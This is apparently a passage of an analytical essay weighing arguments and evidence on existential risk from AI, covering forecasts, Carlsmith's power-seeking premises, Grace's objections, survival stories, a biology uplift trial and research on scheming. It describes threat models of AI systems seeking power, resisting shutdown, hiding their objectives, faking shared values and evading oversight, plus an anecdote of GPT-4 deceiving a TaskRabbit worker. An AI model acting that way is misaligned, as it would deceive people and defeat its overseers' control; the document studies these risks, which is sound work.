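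Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that reliably identifying the better one would take about a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using another common score. The totals are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough. But nobody has answered that many questions either, so the objection still holds.

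They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible. Their further complaint, that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report the upper end of their range, is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, because that is the chance of extinction given everything she knows.

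### What the forecasts and surveys found

The most careful exercise that Narayanan and Kapoor know of is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to change each other's minds. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
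|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The high estimate among the experts is at least a hundred times the low one among the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Participants gave reasons that anyone might give, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers reflect how much different groups worry.

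Surveys of larger groups give similar figures. According to an article in The Conversation, the median estimate among machine learning researchers surveyed is about a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome this century. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the best-known of these surveys has non-response bias. If a quarter of researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 15% of the others do, worried researchers will make up 40% of the replies. Individual opinions vary more. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of the five experts said no, while Hinton has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%.

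These estimates reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published his reasons. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described a panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more. The numbers alarmed people more than the claim that "AI could cause extinction" had, although both rest on much the same knowledge. Policymakers can also misread such numbers as reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

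Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 3% as a measurement. But even if officials ignore such estimates, any decision they make about AI implies some view of the risk. If they reject a measure that they would adopt at a risk of 5%, they are acting as though the risk is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor imply such a view themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They promised to argue for that claim later, but the unreliability of forecasts doesn't support it.

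Another reader pointed out that legislators need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which differs from the risk itself. An asteroid that people are certain to deflect has almost no chance of hitting the Earth, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. With AI, companies already try to make their products controllable, so it is unclear what "the risk without safety measures" would mean. None of the forecasts in the table is an estimate of how much a particular measure would change the risk.

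### Normal or abnormal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller account of their view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that it will change the economy over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

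Their main reason is that a new method has little effect until people turn it into products and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, a widely sold program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

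This seems to conflict with their earlier claim that AI has no suitable reference class. They can answer that they use the comparison with electricity to estimate roughly how fast businesses adopt a technology, not to calculate a chance of extinction. But then the comparison can't show that the chance is small. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

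*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which published it, replied that AI is "profoundly abnormal". The scenario mostly avoids the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because hospitals and factories are slow to adopt new tools, but an AI company can use a new system in its own laboratory on the day it is finished. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, the use of AI in the world, so faster progress inside a laboratory matters much less to them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system could become dangerous before anybody outside the company uses it. Researchers can investigate this, unlike the question of which old technology AI most resembles.

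Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In May 2026 they defended this advice against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" rules. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features that make a measure extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

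Narayanan and Kapoor use computer security as an example. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than a human can. Governments did not ban the tools, and defenders came to benefit from them because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They argue that restricting AI models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

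Resilience works well against attacks that a society can survive and learn from. Its advocates themselves say that the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defenders caught up. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so only measures that work the first time can help prevent it. Screening DNA orders is one such measure, but it would do little against an AI system that escaped control by some other route.

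One can also oppose restrictions without believing that AI is a normal technology. The LessWrong post suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to oppose them, but for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that Western countries must not slow their defences while their enemies speed up their attacks.

### A weak and a strong precautionary principle

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when evidence is incomplete, but people use that name for two very different rules. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version prohibits any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

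The weak version rules out lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing. An AI company could not object to a safety test merely because nobody has proved that its system is dangerous. But the rule applies only where there is a threat, and it does not define how much evidence makes a possibility a threat. It also requires measures to be worth their cost, which depends on how large the risk is, so someone who accepts the rule could support or oppose almost any law on AI.

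The strong version rules out superhuman AI, since nobody can show that it would be safe. But it also rules out a worldwide ban, because AI might have stopped a plague, and by Hansson's test of alternative effects that possibility counts too. Enforcing a ban would also require a great deal of action, which weakens the defence that a ban is merely a decision not to act. Narayanan and Kapoor note that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If the data centre belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, the strike could start a nuclear war, which the 2023 statement used as a comparison for the risk from AI.

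### A tiny probability of a vast loss

Expected value might seem to avoid these problems, because it weighs both sides of a decision. By that standard, a measure is worth taking if:

reduction in the probability of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the measure

American government agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion (8 × 10¹⁶ dollars). A programme that costs $1 billion is then worth it if it reduces the probability of extinction by:

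10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1 in 80 million

Nobody could tell whether a programme had reduced the risk by this much, so its supporters can always claim that it might. If we also count a thousand future people for each one alive today, the required reduction falls to about 1 in 80 billion. And if we treat extinction as infinitely bad, any reduction at all justifies any finite cost. We then can't rank a good programme above one with only a remote chance of helping, because both are worth an infinite amount.

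Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. They point out that societies don't act on this kind of reasoning. An asteroid could wipe us out, but governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because a large one is so unlikely.

The same arithmetic supports opposite policies. Someone could ask for $1 billion to slow AI down because it might kill us, and someone else could ask for $1 billion to speed it up because it might save us. Each would need only a 1 in 80 million effect to justify the spending. Suppose slowing AI has a two in a trillion chance of preventing extinction and a three in a trillion chance of causing it. Slowing AI would then do more harm than good, but no evidence could distinguish those figures from the reverse. When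 the probabilities are that small, a larger possible loss only makes it matter more that we don't know which way the effect goes.

But the comparison with Pascal's wager applies only if the probability is tiny, so it can't settle the dispute about what the probability is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by AI "extremely unlikely" without saying how unlikely. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and it is roughly 50,000 times the risk from asteroids over the same period, if that risk is 10⁻⁹ a year. People who take even that estimate seriously aren't making Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the estimate has no basis, which leaves only a possibility multiplied by a very large number.

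### Three measures and the evidence they need

A government that distrusts all these numbers can still ask what would be lost by adopting a measure if AI turned out to be safe, whether it could undo the measure, and whether the measure might itself cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

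Funding research into how AI systems might escape control and how to prevent it does well on all three questions. Much of the research would be useful anyway, since companies need to know why their products ignore instructions. A government can end a grant at any time, and the research seldom creates a danger itself unless it requires building a more dangerous system. Bengio told Canadian members of parliament that nobody has a crystal ball and that governments should invest so that "we see through this fog better", according to the record on openparliament.ca. A bare possibility is almost enough here, as it was with Hansson's pistol. The funder also needs some reason to think the research could find something out and that the money would not do much more good elsewhere.

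Reporting duties need more evidence because they burden people who may have done nothing wrong. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng argued that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win licensing and reporting rules that small competitors can't afford. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the duties only to the developers of the most powerful systems. To justify such a law, they need evidence that serious incidents happen and that companies would not always disclose them, but they don't need a probability of extinction. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses several incidents from 2026 and warns that a narrow reading of the European rules could leave similar ones unreported. Reports would also give forecasters a record, which they now lack, of how often AI systems cause harm and how serious it is.

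Governments also have a reason to start on such duties early. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, argues that they will need years to build the necessary institutions, so they can't wait until the most powerful systems exist. A government can close a reporting office that turns out to be unnecessary, but without one it can't use the office to analyse a dangerous system when it appears. This argument is much weaker for measures that are expensive from the first day.

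Halting the development of more powerful AI would require the greatest sacrifice of the three, because it would delay every benefit those systems might bring. If a government imposed a halt by decree before any harm had occurred, it would have all the features that Narayanan and Kapoor call extraordinary. Governments can reverse restrictions, as the United States did after trying to limit encryption software in the 1990s, but they can't undo the delay. Supporters of a halt therefore need evidence of how AI would cause a catastrophe, so that they can say which systems to stop and what would make it safe to resume.

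They also need evidence that the halt would hold. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2% if careful developers build superhuman AI first and 10% if careless ones do, and that without a halt each group is equally likely to win. The risk is then 6%. A halt that everyone observes gives researchers time to reduce it to 1%. If only the careful developers observe it, the careless ones win and the risk is 10%. With a probability *h* that everyone observes the halt, it reduces the risk only if:

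1% × *h* + 10% × (1 − *h*) < 6%

which requires *h* to be above 4/9, or about 44%. These figures are invented, but the condition applies to any halt that some developers might ignore. Whether other countries would comply, and whether inspectors could detect cheating, matters as much to the decision as how dangerous AI is. The signatories of the 2023 statement offered no evidence on either point, though they did not ask for a halt.

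## Joseph Carlsmith's argument in stated steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described how AI systems might take power from people, the kind of mechanism that the extinction statement omitted two years later. Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, divided his argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so critics can identify which ones they dispute.

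### Planning, goals and power

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective, as a person does when she gets up early to pack for a flight to New York. Finally, they understand power well enough to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if people tried to switch them off, and they use that knowledge in their plans. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans but lacks the third property because it models nothing beyond the board.

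Such a system might have an objective its designers did not intend. Developers select systems for their behaviour and do not directly control their objectives, so a system may have learned an objective that leads it to behave differently in new situations.

A system with the wrong objective might seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose, and a system whose objective is to increase a company's sales can't do so once people have switched it off. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

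Carlsmith thinks this makes AI different from other dangerous technologies. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A planning system could work to defeat the people trying to stop it. He considers pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo a closer comparison, but they cannot plan. Most of his premises would make no sense if they were about another technology, so his argument passes Hansson's test of alternative causes, which the short argument failed.

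Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most objectives favour power. For example, suppose a system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, there is a 3/4 chance that it will want to stay on. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and examines models by Alexander Turner and colleagues and by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. One difficulty is that even this small example assumes the system's preference is random. Developers try to train systems to accept being switched off, and we can't learn whether they have succeeded by counting the preferences a system might have had.

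### The six premises

The table gives Carlsmith's premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems with the three properties at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
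| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
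| This loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He also explained what made him doubt each premise. The incentives to build planning systems might be weak if collections of specialised programs could do the valuable work without planning. He was especially unsure how hard it would be to build safe systems. Training against visible power-seeking might do much to make systems safe, and tests might reveal most of the remaining faults. But a system might hide its objectives, or competing companies might release it despite knowing the risk.

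A trillion dollars of damage is roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning before losses grew that large, and companies to have strong reasons to prevent them, but he was pessimistic about careless developers and international cooperation. He gave the next premise only 40% because he saw a very big difference between damage on that scale and humans losing control over the world.

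Some of these doubts are now out of date. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems either did not plan or did not understand power in the relevant sense. It is now hard to doubt that companies have incentives to build systems that plan, because they sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. The first premise has also partly come true. Current systems can explain what would follow if someone switched them off, although people still disagree about how far they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Recent trials are better evidence on whether such systems would act on that knowledge against their developers' wishes.

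If we treat the first two premises as certain and leave Carlsmith's other figures alone, the probability of catastrophe becomes:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Progress in AI can therefore nearly double his original estimate without any new evidence that AI is hard to control. But even certainty about the first two premises would not take the product above 10%, so his revised figure means that he had also become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. The arrival date may also affect the later premises. Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control AI systems, and researchers will have much less time if the systems arrive soon.

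### What the numbers are worth

Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements rather than measurements, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warned that he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

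The steps are more useful than the total because a critic can change one estimate and see how the total changes. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures but lowers the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to 4% gets a total of 0.5%. She and Carlsmith can then discuss training methods instead of arguing about whether AI is like electricity.

Researchers can also look for evidence on particular steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims, such as the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Experimenters can test claims like this on existing systems. Carlsmith's argument is far longer than the sentence or two Zoellner wanted, but a version that short would leave experimenters little to test.

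### Whether AI systems would have dangerous goals

In 2022 Katja Grace published on the AI Impacts website a long list of gaps in what she called the basic case for AI risk. The case she criticised is similar to Carlsmith's, and most of her objections apply to one of his premises, though she was not answering him in particular.

Grace begins with what it means for a system to have a goal. The claim that an AI would seek to control everything fits best if the AI is a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action it expects to score highest on some fixed scale. Real systems may be much less consistent. Grace imagines a household robot built from a great many reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. A more sophisticated system might try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and making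 plans, as a human manager would, without trying to take over the world for Walmart's benefit. Companies might favour such systems, since employers generally prefer workers who follow rules to workers who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He did not assume that dangerous systems maximise anything, or that their objectives are simple or constant. His argument therefore doesn't depend on utility maximisers, which are unrealistic, but this makes it harder to predict what his planners would do. The manager-like system plans and may understand power, yet it might never seek power in ways its owners would object to. Whether it seeks power also depends on how long its goals last. As Grace points out, someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better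 player.

Grace next questions how different an AI's goals would be from ours. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, an AI might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace compares this with drawing a face, where a child working from memory may forget the nose but an AI system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. If AI systems learn values from examples as well as they learn faces, the differences may be small enough to live with, just as we live with people whose values differ from ours.

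A reader commenting on Grace's post replied that an AI could observe only behaviour, which includes mistakes and accidents, and would have to infer the values behind it. It is also much harder to test whether a system has understood our values than whether it can draw a face, because anyone can see when a nose is missing. Grace acknowledges that a system might also pretend to share its trainers' values until it was free to act on its own. Good behaviour would then be little evidence of good values. Her comparison is encouraging only if developers can rule out this kind of deception.

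### Whether intelligence would bring power

Grace's last main group of objections concerns the step from intelligent AI to powerful AI. Many people support this step with the second species argument, which is Ngo's strong version of the argument from large impacts. They point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and attribute this to intelligence rather than strength.

Carlsmith uses the comparison as background but calls it "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The earlier species also did not design the later one, as with Alexander's successor species. Carlsmith's six premises do not depend on the comparison, since he argues separately that AI systems might have reasons to seek power.

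Grace doubts that intelligence explains human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average ability in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and shared, and from living in a society that lets him use it. More intelligent creatures also don't always dominate the ones they live alongside, since elephants do not rule gnats and the cleverest people do not run most countries.

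If this is right, an AI slightly more intelligent than any human would not suddenly acquire technology far beyond ours. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system might also have no legal rights, earn no wages and face widespread suspicion. Its work would then enrich its owners rather than the system itself.

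But AI developers can copy their systems. One system as capable as von Neumann might change little, but a million copies that worked quickly and shared what they learned would be more like a new society than a new person. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine millions of AIs of roughly human ability in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. These AIs would not need to be superintelligent, but people would have to give them that much control. Grace's objection therefore weakens the story of a single genius taking over the world more than Carlsmith's premise, which concerns the combined effect of many systems over decades.

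Another of her objections applies to the whole case. If we replace "superhuman AI" with "corporations", much of the argument still seems to work. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet hardly anyone expects them to end civilisation. A defender can reply, as Carlsmith does in a note, that human abilities and values constrain corporations in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of AIs. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the danger depend on how much of the work people hand over to AI, and today's companies still employ people who can refuse an order.

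Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion is compatible with Carlsmith's 5% or 10%, but not with Yudkowsky's 99%, which would require every one of these doubts to be almost certainly mistaken.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Other critics thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that there was at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 but called that number "much too low". He also distrusted the method, because a long chain of steps tends to produce a small number whatever the subject.

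Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, each 99% likely if the earlier ones are true. The conclusion is then about 90% likely, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything would put each step at 90% and arrive at about 35%, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Each of her estimates is only slightly too low, but her total is less than half what it should be. People on LessWrong call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

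Forecasters can also forget that each probability should assume that the earlier steps are true. If safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, a very costly failure is more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith allowed for this when he put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. Someone who pictured the present world instead and said 30%, but kept his other estimates, would get a total of 2.4%.

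Carlsmith knew about both problems. He replied to a reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to divide a claim into parts is also risky, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six. He put the chance that the systems would arrive at 65%, the chance that safe ones would be harder to build at 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe given both at 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to his original figure. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps had not distorted his estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

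A chain of premises can also understate the risk because it describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For instance, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

Adding a route raises the total. Suppose that safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build, but that there is still a 25% chance that careless developers will release dangerous ones. The chance of reaching that stage by either route is then:

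0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 55% and keeping his other figures raises the total from 5.1% to 7.1%. He did not intend his figure to include catastrophes in which people use AI against other people.

Critics can keep raising the estimate by adding routes to catastrophe, or keep lowering it by adding steps, so they need to justify each addition. A new step should be necessary for the catastrophe, and a new route should be one that the existing premises don't already cover. Soares's complaint is a fair warning about the method, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low. For that, he needs reasons to assign higher probabilities to particular premises or to add particular routes.

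### Starting from doom

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four main ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any that tried.

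They compare these stories to four slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops some dangers and lets others through its holes. Humanity is destroyed only if all four slices fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one works when the earlier ones have failed, then:

chance of destruction = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters:

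| Forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, a ratio that exaggerates how much they disagree. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the ratio between the two chances of survival. Those are about 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the strong optimist, which differ by a factor of less than three.

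They cannot compare these results directly with Carlsmith's, because he considered the years up to 2070, while they consider a few thousand years. They also don't count it as destruction if AIs take political control but leave people free to run their own lives, which Carlsmith might well count as a catastrophe.

The long period makes survival much harder. Human overseers make mistakes and off switches can fail, so some risk will remain each year. If that risk stays at 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 3,000 years is only about 5%. If it instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep creating periods of danger. That is possible, but it is a forecast about safety research over thousands of years, and few people could make one with much confidence either way.

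### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories of destruction. This is partly fair, because anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% puts survival at 99% and should be able to give reasons for such confidence. It is also useful to find out that a critic is relying on something she would think unlikely if asked directly, such as a worldwide ban.

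But a sceptic can doubt each survival story and still think there is a good chance of survival, without knowing which story will come true. Similarly, a driver who thinks each of four roads has a 50% chance of being open can be confident of getting home, because the chance that all four are closed is only about 6%. The moderate optimist in the table is in the same position.

The choice of default matters more. Cappelen and colleagues' second premise is that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, which treats destruction as what happens unless something prevents it. They offer reasons, such as competition for resources and the struggle over who controls whom. But Grace doubts these reasons, and Carlsmith needed three premises to get from the existence of dangerous systems to the loss of human power. A sceptic who rejects that default shouldn't be faulted for not telling a survival story,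 because she is challenging a premise that its proponents should defend.

The complaint about multiplying steps also applies to this method. Adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance of working lowers the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that even people who give an 80% chance to scientific barriers or a ban must give at least a 75% chance to harmless goals or oversight to keep the total risk below 5%. The arithmetic is correct (20% × 25% = 5%), and they describe such confidence as quite strong. Yet Carlsmith, who was worried about the risk, implied a 90% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe once people had built the systems and had strong incentives to use them, though over a much shorter period. Whether 75% is too confident depends on evidence about goals and oversight, which reversing the question doesn't provide.

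### Analogies and the charge of vagueness

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies to explain why a superhuman AI would want things its makers never intended. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who use contraception and eat sweeteners with no food value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similarly unintended desires in AI.

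The analogy with evolution is good evidence that selecting for a kind of behaviour doesn't guarantee a matching goal, but it can't show how often the goal fails to match. A critic could answer that people have bred dogs for friendliness and most dogs are friendly. The critic could add that natural selection had no foresight, while developers can test a system, find what went wrong and retrain it. Carlsmith made much the same point about chimpanzees, although he also found the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". To decide which analogy fits, researchers have to study how trained systems behave in situations they did not meet in training, and that evidence would make the analogy unnecessary.

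Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who think AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken a vague conceptual argument about incentives for proof. He said the argument rests on many hidden assumptions, including that an AI system will consistently pursue a single narrow goal. Amodei wrote that his company's researchers had found AI systems to be far more complicated than that, which supports Grace's doubts about utility maximisers.

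Amodei's company sells AI systems, so he has an interest in believing that people can manage them. But he still thought that powerful systems might behave destructively, for stranger and less predictable reasons. In an earlier interview, which Cappelen and colleagues quote, he had stressed the need to demonstrate specific risks, because people who were worried could then point only to "a line on a graph". His criticism is strong against a book that claims near-certainty, but it has much less force against Carlsmith, who wrote his assumptions down and put only a 40% probability on the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones.

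## Trials and incidents of 2025 and 2026 as evidence

Amodei wanted people who worry about AI to demonstrate specific risks, and by the autumn of 2026 there was much more evidence to examine. Researchers had measured how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory, and AI agents had broken into a company's computers without anyone telling them to. Each finding replaces a specific claim about what AI could do with an observation, but neither shows AI taking power from humanity.

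### Novices in a laboratory

One of the routes to catastrophe that Hendrycks described is the use of AI to create biological weapons. The danger depends partly on whether AI can guide untrained people through difficult laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

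The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

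The result is still some evidence against AI having doubled the odds of success. Given nine successes in all, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling at about 29%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is wide enough that AI might reduce the chance of success or more than double it. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps measured, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. But Hong and colleagues turned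 to the combined analysis because few participants had completed the tasks, so it deserves more caution than an analysis planned from the start.

The trial can't show whether an effect of this size is dangerous, because that depends on how many people are trying to make a weapon and how many of them would succeed without AI. Five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, so AI is responsible only for the danger it adds to what already exists. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

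The models also limit what the trial can show. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Many participants may not have used the models effectively. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave beginners a very large advantage, but it leaves open whether a 2026 model could help a trained biologist make something deadly.

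### Chimpanzees and scheming

Other research concerns what AI systems do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. By 2025 several groups had reported "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Their field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it.

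Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

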